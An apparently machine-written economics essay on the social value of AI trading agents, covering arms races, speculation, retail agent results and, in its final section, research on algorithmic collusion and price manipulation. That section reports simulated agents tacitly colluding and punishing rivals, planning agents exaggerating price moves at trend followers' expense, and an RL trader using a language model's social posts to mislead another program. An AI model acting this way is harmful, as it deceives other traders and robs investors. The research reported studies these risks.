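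A bank keeps buying expertise until the last dollar it spends brings in one dollar. If *r* is below 1, that last dollar produces less than one dollar of value for society.

Kurlat's 2016 working paper applied the formula to venture capital, where funds choose start-ups to invest in, and to junk-bond underwriting, where investment banks vet and sell the bonds of risky companies.

| | Venture capital | Junk-bond underwriting |
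|---|---|---|
| Share of investments that turn out bad (*f*) | 65–66% | 9% |
| Return per dollar invested (*α*) | $1.26 | $1.046 |
| Response of good sales to 1% more money (*η*) | 0.89–1.14% | 1.13% |
| Social gain per extra private dollar (*r*) | $0.64–$0.83 | $0.15 |

The two industries differ mainly in how far the price falls below the value of a good asset. Underwriters pay about 87% of what a good junk bond is worth, so one more sale adds only about 13% of the bond's value. Venture capitalists pay about 27% of what a successful start-up is worth to them, so attracting one more good founder adds a much larger share of the start-up's value.

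Other versions gave similar results. The ratio was 0.73 for venture capital and 0.18 for junk bonds in Kurlat's 2017 draft, and 0.16 for junk bonds in the 2019 article. The hardest part to estimate is *η*, because money often flows into an industry when its prospects improve. The working paper's main estimate for junk bonds relied on 585 bonds issued between 1987 and 1990. The underwriter Drexel Burnham Lambert, which had over 40% of the market, went bankrupt in 1990 as the economy was entering a recession, so the effects of the bankruptcy and the recession are hard to separate. Using different years gave values from 0.09 to 0.26. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimate hardly changed in the published version, which used a much larger sample of 30,193 bonds issued between 1977 and 2010, described in Kurlat's online appendix.

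The method measures only the effect of the last dollar spent on expertise. An *r* of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that 84% of all spending on expertise is waste, and we can't tell from it how much smaller the industry should be.

It also depends on what kind of mistake expertise prevents. The formula assumes that banks sometimes take a bad asset for a good one. If they instead overlook good assets, Kurlat shows that *r* can be above or below 1, and there is no clear way to measure it. AI could help a lender avoid either mistake, by rejecting borrowers who will default or by finding reliable borrowers whom other lenders turn down. Finding those reliable borrowers could easily be worth more to society than to the lender.

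Nobody seems to have applied the method to AI trading. It would suit an AI lender better than an agent that trades shares, because a loan either defaults or doesn't, while a share purchase is rarely a clear success or failure. A researcher would also need to find a sudden change in the money available to AI traders that was unrelated to their prospects. Until someone applies the method to AI trading agents, using the junk-bond figure for them would be a guess.

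### Spending and profit at trading firms

Some trading firms now spend on AI at a scale once unusual outside technology companies. In April 2026, the cloud-computing company CoreWeave (2026) announced that the trading firm Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its AI computing platform. Jane Street also invested $1 billion in CoreWeave's shares, but that isn't a cost of trading, because it can sell the shares later. The $6 billion is a commitment, so it should not be compared with a single year's profit, and it doesn't include the pay of the people who build the models.

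Even complete figures for spending and profit would not be enough to work out how much of the spending was wasted, because the same figures are consistent with a loss or a gain to society. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on AI, and its trading income rises by $150 million. If all of that income comes from rivals, society loses up to $100 million. But suppose the income comes from investors who used to find trading too expensive, and who now trade because the AI lets the firm offer better prices. If they are still $50 million better off after paying the firm $150 million, society gains $100 million.

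As with data and fast connections, part of the spending may be a transfer, even when it goes to pay. If a trading firm gives an engineer $1 million a year to leave a job where she produced $300,000 of value a year, society loses that $300,000, and the other $700,000 moves from the firm's owners to the engineer.

Profit is an equally poor guide to overinvestment. In the bond example, the two firms earn a combined $2 million when neither buys the software and $1.6 million when both do. An arms race can therefore lower profits while wasting resources, so a regulator who looked only for unusually profitable firms would miss it.

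### What happens when AI gets cheaper

Cheaper AI can raise or lower total spending on research. The table applies Grossman and Stiglitz's formulas to a market of 1,000 traders with the same caution as before and a fixed amount of noise.

| Cost of research | Traders who buy it | Total spending | Share of research findings the price reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 93 | $28,000 | 18% |
| $150 | 273 | $41,000 | 65% |
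| $75 | 455 | $34,000 | 84% |
| $37.50 | 688 | $26,000 | 92% |

The first halving of the cost of research nearly triples the number of buyers, so total spending rises. Later halvings add proportionally fewer buyers, because the market price already reveals most of what they would learn, so total spending falls. The market price becomes more informative with each halving. But everyone in this model buys the same research. Real traders can also use cheaper AI to get better forecasts than their rivals, although this advantage shrinks as others upgrade, as it did in Shimao's simulated market.

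Spending in the bargaining game has a similar turning point. Suppose 60% accuracy used to cost $500,000 a year, and costs again rose with the square of accuracy above chance. Each firm would have chosen 55% accuracy and spent $125,000. If AI halves the cost of every level of accuracy, both firms move up to the 60% ceiling and spend $250,000 each. If the cost halves again, they stay at 60% and spend $125,000 each.

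Cheaper AI therefore leads the firms to compete at higher accuracy until they reach the ceiling, and after that it saves them money. Speed races have no such ceiling, so cheaper technology leaves total spending about the same. The increase in accuracy from 55% to 60% also makes half of the trades fail in the volatile period, when all of them would have survived at 55%.

*Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2025) models firms that divide their staff between creating value and taking it from rivals. If AI makes all firms better at creating value, this division stays the same, because there is also more for rivals to take. But firms move staff into taking value if AI makes them all even slightly better at it.

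For example, suppose two rival firms each have 100 employees, who either create value or take it from the other firm. Both activities have diminishing returns, so a team needs four times the staff to achieve twice as much. At first, each firm assigns 16 people to taking. A new AI system then doubles what staff can create and makes them 25% more effective at taking. Each firm now assigns 25 people to taking, so the value created for society rises by 89%, instead of the 100% it would have risen if staffing had not changed. In a trading firm, creating value could mean supplying liquidity, and taking it could mean trading ahead of other firms' large orders.

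Glode and Ordoñez also cite Farboodi and Veldkamp's *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (2020), in which better technology leads traders to study other people's trades more than asset values. The paper predicts that traders will keep processing both kinds of data in the long run, so research into asset values need not disappear.

Evidence from outside trading suggests that much better forecasts can bring modest benefits. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, found that American companies' forecasts of their own revenue a year ahead became 24% to 41% more accurate between 2002 and 2022. In their model of the economy, better data processing over those two decades raised productivity by 3.8% to 4.4%. People's welfare rose by only 0.3% in the version where companies freely use what they know about customers to charge each one as much as possible, and so spend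 too much on information. It rose by 1.4% in the version where companies use information efficiently, which is still less than half the productivity gain. These percentages don't carry over to trading firms, which make their money differently.

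## Speculation between traders who disagree, and what retail AI agents earn

A better forecast earns money only if somebody agrees to trade at the wrong price, and it isn't obvious why anyone would. A person who offers a share for $100 may need the cash, but may also know something bad about the company, so a careful buyer has to consider both possibilities.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this suspicion can stop trade altogether. Suppose people start with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that helps them share risk or raise cash. Each then privately learns something. Their estimates of a share's value now differ, but there is still no trade that all of them would accept.

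In a simple example, a share is worth $100 plus two adjustments, each equally likely to be anything from −$5 to +$5. The owner knows one adjustment, a possible buyer knows the other, and they can trade only at $100. If each considered only their own adjustment, the owner would sell when hers was negative and the buyer would buy when his was positive. But his adjustment would then average $2.50 when he buys, so she should sell only if hers is below −$2.50. He can work this out too, and adjustments below −$2.50 average −$3.75, so he should buy only if his is above $3.75. His adjustment then averages about $4.38 when he buys, so she should sell only if hers is below about −$4.38. The reasoning continues until neither will trade.

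The proof requires common knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey explain that everyone must know that the trade suits all sides, know that the others know this, and so on without end. People who stop after one or two steps of this reasoning will still trade, and in the experiments Galanis cites, most people stop after two.

Morris's *Trade and Information* lists the theorem's other conditions: traders don't enjoy risk for its own sake, no useful trades remain to be made, and traders' starting beliefs are compatible. A noise trader who needs cash violates the second condition. Two traders who have seen the same evidence and still disagree violate the third, and neither treats the other's offer as a warning because each thinks the other is mistaken.

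### A trade that both sides expect to win

The legal scholar Lynn Stout (1997), in *Technology, Transactions Costs, and Investor Welfare*, gives an example. One investor owns a share that she thinks is worth $100. Another investor thinks it is worth $105 and buys it from her for $102. Each pays a broker $1. The seller expects to gain $1 and the buyer expects to gain $2. If the share turns out to be worth $105, the buyer gains $2 and the seller loses $4. If it is worth $100, the seller gains $1 and the buyer loses $3. Together they expected to gain $3, but in either case they lose the $2 they paid the brokers.

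Two conflicting forecasts can't both be right, but most other trade doesn't depend on one side being wrong. When one person prefers a horse to $1,000 and another prefers the $1,000, both can get what they wanted, because neither preference is a mistake.

Stout's main conclusion was that cheaper trading could leave the average investor worse off. If the commission falls from $1 to 40 cents and people speculate three times as often, they spend $1.20 instead of $1. Stout was writing about trading over computer networks, which lowered commissions and the cost of research. AI trading agents also reduce the time and attention each trade takes, and an agent can reconsider its owner's portfolio every few minutes, even while the owner sleeps.

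### The belief-neutral criterion

Economists usually approve of a trade if everyone involved expects to gain, as both sides of a bet do. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) offers a way to object to such a trade without knowing who is right. An outcome is called belief-neutral inefficient if, under each trader's belief and every weighted average of those beliefs, some other arrangement would leave everyone better off.

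In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but to settle the bet they had to cut the pillow open and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expected to come out $55 ahead, but together they were certain to lose $50.

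A bet can also be wasteful because it adds risk. Suppose Ann thinks an event has a 70% chance and Ben thinks 30%. Each has $5,000 and bets $1,000 at even odds through a platform that charges each $10. If their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, as in Hirshleifer's corn model, we can calculate the certain gain or loss that each would find as good as the bet.

| True probability of the event | Value of the bet to Ann | Value of the bet to Ben | Total |
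|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as Ann believes | +$303 | −$493 | −$190 |
| 50% | −$111 | −$111 | −$222 |
| 30%, as Ben believes | −$493 | +$303 | −$190 |

Both are eager to bet, because each values the bet as much as a guaranteed $303. But when both values are calculated using the same probability, their total is negative for every probability from 30% to 70%, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient. Even if Ann is right about the odds, both would be better off if they canceled the bet and Ben paid her $400.

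Only $20 of the loss is the fee, which is a transfer if it is pure profit for the platform. The remaining $170 to $202 is the cost of a risk that neither trader faced before the bet, and it lowers *R* in the social-value sum.

The criterion can't settle every case. Suppose Ann wants to spend $1,000 on a market stall. She expects it to return $1,500 and Ben expects $800, so the stall is worth building under her belief but not under his. The criterion can still approve some trades between people who disagree. A farmer and a miller who fix the price of wheat in advance may each think they got the better deal, but the agreement is worth making whoever is right if it protects both from a large enough risk.

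### Fun and information

People may enjoy betting. If Ann and Ben would each pay $120 for the excitement, their bet has positive value under every belief in the table. This is consistent with the criterion, since enjoyment is a taste. But it is hard to tell someone who is paying for fun from someone who has overestimated their chances, because both place the same bet. One test is whether the person would still bet if they were convinced that the odds were even.

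Bets can also reveal information that outsiders use, as farmers might use a drought forecast. The criterion covers only the people whose welfare is in the calculation, so any benefit to outsiders, *D*, must be added before a bet can be called a waste for society. Stout replies that this benefit doesn't always exceed what traders spend, since day-to-day changes in a share's price rarely affect what the company does. This defense doesn't apply to a bet on an asset whose price guides no decision.

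### 3,505 agents with real money

The case for letting people speculate through AI trading agents would be stronger if the agents made money for their owners. The largest record of their results comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from DXRG, the company that ran both of the platforms it describes. DXRG chose what to measure and had an interest in good results, which makes the poor results it reported easier to believe.

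On the first platform, DX Terminal Pro, owners gave 3,505 agents real ether to trade for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. Owners could set five sliders, including risk and trade size, and write a strategy in ordinary language, but only the agents could choose trades. At intervals, the platform eliminated the least valuable token and used the money in that token's pool to buy the leading one.

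All the agents used the same language model, Qwen3-235B, and saw the same market data, but 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought a token and others sold it. In an earlier paper on the same platform, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), Barton and colleagues attribute this to differences in the owners' settings and strategies and in what each agent already held. The 92.9% figure is a loose measure of disagreement, since a period counts even if it has a single sale among hundreds of purchases. At other times many agents traded in the same direction, and on the third day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

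Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median return was 0.492 times the stake, a loss of about 51%. But owners as a group withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92%. The accounts together lost a much smaller share than the typical account did, so either a few accounts must have won a great deal or large accounts must have done much better than small ones. In both cases, most of what the losers lost probably went to other owners.

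The agents paid 2.3% on every trade. On about $20 million of trading, that comes to roughly $460,000, or $131 per agent:

| Fee | Rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol fee, charged by the platform | 2.0% | $400,000 |
| Fee for those who supplied the token pools | 0.3% | $60,000 |

The $400,000 is the most DXRG could have earned from fees, because somebody also had to pay for 7.5 million language model calls. If an ether was worth about $2,000 at the time, the 395 ether that owners didn't withdraw were worth about $790,000, and fees would account for more than half of that.

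The typical account lost half its money, but most of that loss must have come from buying tokens that then fell in price, rather than from fees. An agent would have to trade its whole balance about 30 times to lose half of it to fees alone. At the same ether price, the agents' total trading was only about twice the amount deposited, so fees took less than 5% of the average stake.

DXRG, the operator, had encouraged the agents to trade. In tests before the launch, agents often declined to buy or sell because of the fee, and DXRG treated this as a fault. It moved the sentence about fees next to a reminder that these tokens typically move 10% to 50% in a day. The share of decisions not to trade that were mainly about fees then fell from 32.5% to less than 10%. It was reasonable for DXRG to want agents to weigh the fee without fixating on it. But the platform earned a fee whenever agents traded,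 and given how the typical account ended up, their original reluctance looks like good judgment.

Owners who told their agent when to sell, or asked for specific changes to its settings, were 4.2 times as likely to profit as those who only asked it to outperform or to pick winners. This is a correlation, and owners who gave specific instructions may also have differed in other ways. Even if better instructions caused the difference, they would mainly change which owners won, because the memecoins earned nothing and the winners' profits came from other accounts.

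Memecoin prices don't guide any investment, so the information defense doesn't apply here, though the entertainment defense might. DXRG (2026) advertised the event as a "battle royale" and warned that agents might act unpredictably with real money. But according to DXRG, more than 1,500 people had put in over $6.1 million by the launch, an average of about $4,000 each. That is a lot to risk on a game, although people with large accounts may have raised the average.

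### A second fleet, mostly with simulated money

DXRG's next platform opened in June 2026. Its agents trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, at prices from the exchange Hyperliquid. Most of the accounts are simulated and start with $10,000. In the week to August 15, 117 agents were active and 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of 4,828 ordinary traders' accounts on Hyperliquid.

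The test lasted only a week, and about 78% of the agents' trades were bets on rising prices, compared with 60% of the ordinary traders', so falling prices would have hurt the agents more. The ordinary traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who had already lost most of their money. The simulation, however, made the agents' results look better, because it let them trade any amount at the current price and left out the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to one another.

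The agents' longer record, from June 8 to July 26, is also poor. They lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fee. They tended to buy what had just gone up. Prices had moved an average of 1.4% in the direction of the agent's bet in the four hours before a trade, but showed no clear movement in that direction in the four hours after.

The agents also didn't adjust their borrowing to each market's risk. They typically took positions five times as large as the money behind them, whether prices were calm or nearly six times as volatile. The median position lost 0.1% in the calmest markets and 1% in the most volatile. The platform forcibly closed 205 positions, or 3.2%, because their losses had grown too large, and these made up 74% of gross losses. Most of this money was simulated, so nobody gained it. With real money, an agent's owner would bear the kind of added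 risk that makes Ann and Ben's bet wasteful.

### Separating skill from exposure

Leveraged bets and memecoins are a harsh test. An agent that buys shares in large companies should do better, if only because shares usually rise over time. To find out whether such an agent has any skill, we need its alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market or to common investment styles doesn't explain:

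Return above cash = alpha + market exposure × market's return above cash + returns from other styles

Suppose the market beats cash by 10% in a year, and an agent keeps half its money in a broad mix of shares and the rest in cash. It will beat cash by 5% without any skill. Investors call the agent's market exposure its beta, which here is 0.5. If the agent beats cash by 6% and follows no particular style, the extra 1% is its alpha. The 5% is a private gain, but it is the usual reward for bearing the risk of owning shares, not money won from other traders, and the owner could get it more cheaply from an index fund.

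In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (November 2026), Wang tested six language models on 56 large American companies. The agents started with $100,000 and made decisions every five trading days, using prices and news headlines that were public at the time. Wang replayed three periods and recorded 91 runs. The table covers the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates so the models could not easily rely on memory.

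| | Rising market, January to November 2026 | Falling market, 2022 | Crash and rebound, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Best model, average return | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model, average return | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Average share of agents' money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

The agents lost less than the index fund in 2022 mainly because they held fewer shares. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March, so they missed much of the rebound.

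None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence. Returns vary so much in a single year that the test could only have detected an alpha of about 14% or more, and even a fraction of that would be excellent for a professional fund manager. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a likely range from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves little room for a useful positive alpha.

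Wang also compared each of the agents' trades with a trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. A trader with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, but good news didn't predict the next week's returns. In tests with two of the models, the agents earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines.

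These results resemble what theory predicts for agents that learn only from prices, which is that they can't beat well-informed people. Wang's agents also read the news, but everyone else had read it too. The agents were much better at following instructions. Telling one model to hold 30% of its money in cash when markets looked risky lowered its share holdings by an average of 30 percentage points. An owner who wants to keep a portfolio within set limits could therefore benefit from an agent with no alpha, and this use adds to *R*.

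### Evidence on stronger models

Wang tested small and medium-sized models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents had no research tools or long-term memory. A stronger model might find something in the same public information that these missed.

Barton and colleagues ran one test that included a leading model, Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 they gave it and two other models 416 situations that the platform's agents had faced over seven days. All three fell short of the best achievable result by about 2.6% on average, with no measurable difference between them, and their choices ranked no better than chance. Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run, compared with $8 for Qwen3.7-plus. But each model received only the information the platform had prepared for its usual agents, so the test couldn't measure how well a stronger model might do if it chose what to investigate.

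Options are harder to trade than shares because their value depends on timing and volatility as well as on the direction of the price. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, chosen partly for their cost, on market data from 2025. When the models used options to protect a portfolio, all eight earned less than they would have by holding it unprotected, although seven reduced their worst losses, which is the purpose of protection. With options that expired the same day, three models made small profits on average before paying the typical bid-ask spread, but none did after paying it.

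Skilled use of AI can still earn money from trading, as the Kalshi start-up's $2 million shows. But the start-up built a specialized system, whereas an ordinary customer just gives a general-purpose model a brokerage account and a paragraph of instructions. No result here shows that such a customer can expect to beat the market.

If retail agents trade often without an advantage, other traders will treat them as noise traders. Their losses then help pay for liquidity and research. A pension fund's trading losses do the same, but the fund usually gets something it needed from the trade.

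### How profit leaderboards reward risk and luck

Websites and researchers often rank AI models by how much money they make trading. In one well-known contest, Alpha Arena, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. These rankings are easy to understand, but a prospective owner can learn very little from them.

Suppose 20 agents have no skill, and ten of them take twice as much risk as the others. If their returns are independent and normally distributed, one of the ten risky agents will finish first about 89% of the time. One of them will also finish last just as often, but people choosing an agent mostly look at the top of the list. A developer who wants to win a short contest therefore has a reason to take more risk than any customer would want.

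Luck can reorder a ranking even when every agent takes the same risk. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. With that much variation, confirming that an agent had a true alpha of 3% a year would take about 23 years of returns, and its model would be obsolete long before then.

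*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 30 days of simulated trading at live prices in April and May. When the agents could search a large set of tools, pairs of models swapped places in the profit ranking 21 times, while the ranking by how well they used the tools never changed. Among these agents, Grok 4.20 earned the most but had the lowest score for tool use. Good tool use may not matter much for profit over a month, but a month's profit was clearly a poor guide to ability.

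Backtests, which replay past markets, avoid the wait but can show profits that nobody could have earned. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many backtests do, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. But many of those headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news before it was published. When Wang released each headline at its actual time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07%.

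Customers choosing an agent need to know whether past winners keep winning. Among the agents on DXRG's second platform, the correlation between an agent's rank in one period and its rank in the next was 0.018, indistinguishable from zero. Customers who moved their money to the previous period's winner would have been picking almost at random but feeling more confident than before, and that confidence makes people willing to take the other side of a bet.

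## Profit from collusion and manipulation

An AI trading agent earns more from its information when its rivals compete less aggressively. If its owner rewards it only for profit, it will learn whatever behavior is profitable. That can include behavior that weakens competition, even if the agent doesn't understand why it is profitable.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose two agents know that a share priced at $100 is worth $103, and the price rises by $1 for every 10,000 shares they buy in total. Each agent's purchases make the shares more expensive for both.

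| | Shares each agent buys | Price | Profit per agent | Loss to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximizes its own profit | 10,000 | $102.00 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Both buy an eighth less | 8,750 | $101.75 | $10,938 | $21,875 |
| Both act as a single cartel | 7,500 | $101.50 | $11,250 | $22,500 |

The cartel buys fewer shares but pays less for them. Its extra profit comes entirely from the sellers, and the price ends up further from $103.

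Each member of the cartel can increase its immediate profit by cheating. If one agent buys 7,500 shares, the other can earn $12,656 by buying 11,250, which cuts the first agent's profit to $8,438. But if cheating leads to two rounds of full competition, the cheater forgoes $2,500 in those rounds, more than the $1,406 it gained. A cartel can therefore last if its members detect and respond to cheating. Regulators have generally assumed that people can't do this without communicating.

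### A market of trial-and-error traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether trading software can collude. In each round of its simulated market, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. In the main version, two software agents know exactly what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group, called reversal investors here, ignores news and buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average value. These could be retail traders who follow chart patterns, or pension funds buying a hedge. A market maker sets the price and tries to limit both its pricing errors and the amount of the asset it holds.

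Each agent sees the previous round's price and the values of the previous and current assets, but not its rival's orders. Its reward is its trading profit, which is the asset's value minus the price, times the quantity it bought.

The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of scores for 15 order sizes in each of 3,100 situations, and after every round it updates one of them:

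New score = 99% × old score + 1% × (profit + 95% × best score available next round)

The last term makes the agent take future profits into account. The agent picks orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions, and continued each one until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

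### Punishment and bad luck

With little noise trading and many reversal investors, the agents learned to punish each other. They made about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. This is close to the middle row of the table above.

To find out why the agents traded cautiously, Dou and colleagues forced one of them to place a larger order. That agent gained in that round at its rival's expense. In the next round both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to cautious trading. Very small disturbances to the price caused no reaction. When the agents could no longer see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that they had been using it to detect and punish each other's aggressive trading.

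The agents learned this without reasoning about rivals. Large orders paid well while everyone was trading at random, so both agents adopted them, and then profits and scores fell. Occasional experiments showed that smaller orders paid better after a round of moderate price movement. Small orders also kept price movements moderate, so the habit reinforced itself. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still had the higher score and served as the punishment.

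When noise trading was heavy or there were few reversal investors, the price revealed too little about what the rival had done. The agents still limited their orders because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order can lose a lot if noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price. The agent then gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. After good luck, it scores large orders too highly, but it keeps placing them, and later results bring the score back down. Either agent could have earned more by placing larger orders, but both profited because they shared the same bias.

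| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many reversal investors | Heavy noise, or few reversal investors |
| Reaction when a rival trades harder | Aggressive trading in the next round | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | More extra profit | Almost none |

Extra profit was therefore lowest at intermediate levels of noise. It also shrank under both mechanisms as the number of agents rose towards nine.

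A market can produce sensible prices even if its traders make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may all make the same mistakes.

### Who pays, and what society loses

In the market with little noise, each agent earned about 54 units of money on average, and the reversal investors lost 108. With heavy noise, the agents earned about the same, but 20 of the 108 came from noise traders. When noise was two and a half times that level, the reversal investors gained 16 and the noise traders lost 125.

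Most of this transfer would have happened without collusion. If profits in the first case were 10% above the competitive level, competitive trading would have produced about 98 of the 108. Collusion added the other 10, which is also a transfer. The simulation can't directly show any further loss, because the noise traders place the same orders whatever they cost and nobody outside the market uses the price.

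Less informative prices can do more harm than the transfer. Dou and colleagues found that prices became less informative as collusion increased, under both mechanisms. They measure informativeness by how much informed traders' orders vary compared with noise traders' orders. This measure falls 23% when the agents in the first table buy an eighth less, and 44% when they act as a cartel.

Few people make decisions based on the price of an option that is about to expire, so the loss there is probably small. The loss could be large for a company that learns from its share price. In the earlier example of a $100 million project, the market's response was worth $9 million to the company. If the speculators had traded an eighth less, it would have been worth about $7.8 million. That $1.2 million loss is more than ten times the speculators' entire profit of $114,000.

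The evidence that collusion deters trades is weaker. Dou and colleagues found that collusion reduced liquidity, which they measure by how little of a noise trader's order the market maker ends up holding. But when there are many reversal investors, their formulas imply that the market maker holds less than a millionth of each order with or without collusion. The price a noise trader pays hardly changes, so few people would have a reason to stop trading. The effect is larger in Albert Kyle's 1985 model, on which the study builds, where two informed traders raise the price impact of everyone's orders by 6% when they act as one.

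Similar caution among market makers would drive away more trade. In slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang cites Colliard and colleagues' finding that Q-learning market makers don't undercut one another, which keeps the bid-ask spread wide. But in Yang's own work, caution prevented crises, because speculators that used Q-learning were less likely to attack a currency.

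### Whether to call it collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the study's use of "collusion" because the word implies a secret agreement, while the study's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Brown counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the study's 44 pages.

Brown has a point, since every informed trader holds back to some extent to avoid moving the price, and nobody calls that a conspiracy. Dou and colleagues anticipate this objection by defining collusion through behavior. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. They concede that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the stricter definition used in earlier research on pricing algorithms. The sellers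 in the first table lose the same amount whatever we call it, but anyone trying to stop it needs to know the cause. Agents can use punishment only if they can monitor each other, while a better learning method might remove a bias.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether trading agents punish a rival for cheating on a cartel. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. At the normal noise level, Q-learning agents had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading, yet the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. Agents that cared only about the current round, and so had no reason to fear punishment, traded even less aggressively. With a tenth of the noise, rivals reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable.

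Tran and Yu's results strongly support the learning bias, which went away when the agents also updated their scores for orders they hadn't placed. The results are weaker evidence against punishment, because Tran and Yu describe a market with only informed traders, noise traders and a market maker, and Dou and colleagues also predict no effective punishment without reversal investors.

### From simple learners to deployed agents

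The simulated agents took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle into stable behavior. At one round per second during American trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. Yang doubts that real firms train their software for that long, that market conditions stay the same while they do, or that the firms have enough data.

Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such software in simulated markets before they use it, as carmakers do with self-driving cars. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, adds that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but an AI agent doesn't distinguish it from a real market. That is reasonable as a point about the agent, but it doesn't address how the market itself may differ. An agent that learned to trade cautiously against a copy of itself may face rivals in a real market that learned different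 strategies. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview about the study, Goldstein says that identical algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it.

Dou and colleagues are more modest in a March 2025 draft, describing their study as a qualitative proof of concept and acknowledging that current AI trading algorithms may not rely exclusively on Q-learning. They also argue that firms might stay with simple algorithms, since one firm's upgrade would push the others to upgrade until nobody made much profit. When the simulated agents could choose how carefully to learn, they often settled on a cruder setting, although, according to the draft, a single agent could have gained by switching to a better one. The arms races in speed and expertise suggest that real firms would make that switch.

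Language-model agents show less sign of collusion in trading. In Tran and Yu's market, GPT-5.5 traded about as aggressively as predicted for competing traders. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did not adjust its orders to the amount of noise trading, so it looked extremely competitive in a thin market and like a cartel member in a deep one. High profits are also not enough to establish collusion. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B trained against copies of itself and in one setting earned 15% more than the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But it had learned to order exactly the number that its instructions gave as the asset's value, and it did the same when it traded alone.

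Other experiments involve goods rather than financial assets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers in a market for 30 rounds. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and groups that mixed different models did not always collude less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents that set product prices generally weakened collusion. However, a difference in model size alone did not weaken it and could even help it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's high price.

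Nobody has shown that any of this happens between firms in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model trading agents, found no study that recorded coordination across firms in live trading. Such a study would be hard to do because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

### Moving a price to profit from the move

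Colluding traders slow a price's movement towards what an asset is worth. A manipulator pushes the price away from it and profits from other people's mistaken reactions. Suppose a manipulator drives up the price of a share worth $100 and makes $20,000 by selling before the price falls back. The people it trades with lose $20,000 in total. The price begins and ends at $100, so it contains no new information. Anyone who relied on the inflated price may have made a worse decision, which lowers *D* in the social-value sum, and the resources spent on the scheme add to *C*.

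Learning agents can discover this strategy in simulations. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) describes agents that plan how their trades will affect later prices. When enough other investors followed trends, the agents learned, without communicating, to exaggerate price movements together and then reverse their positions at the trend followers' expense. According to Goldstein, agents that only react to past results did not behave this way.

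Agents can also influence prices through what people read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

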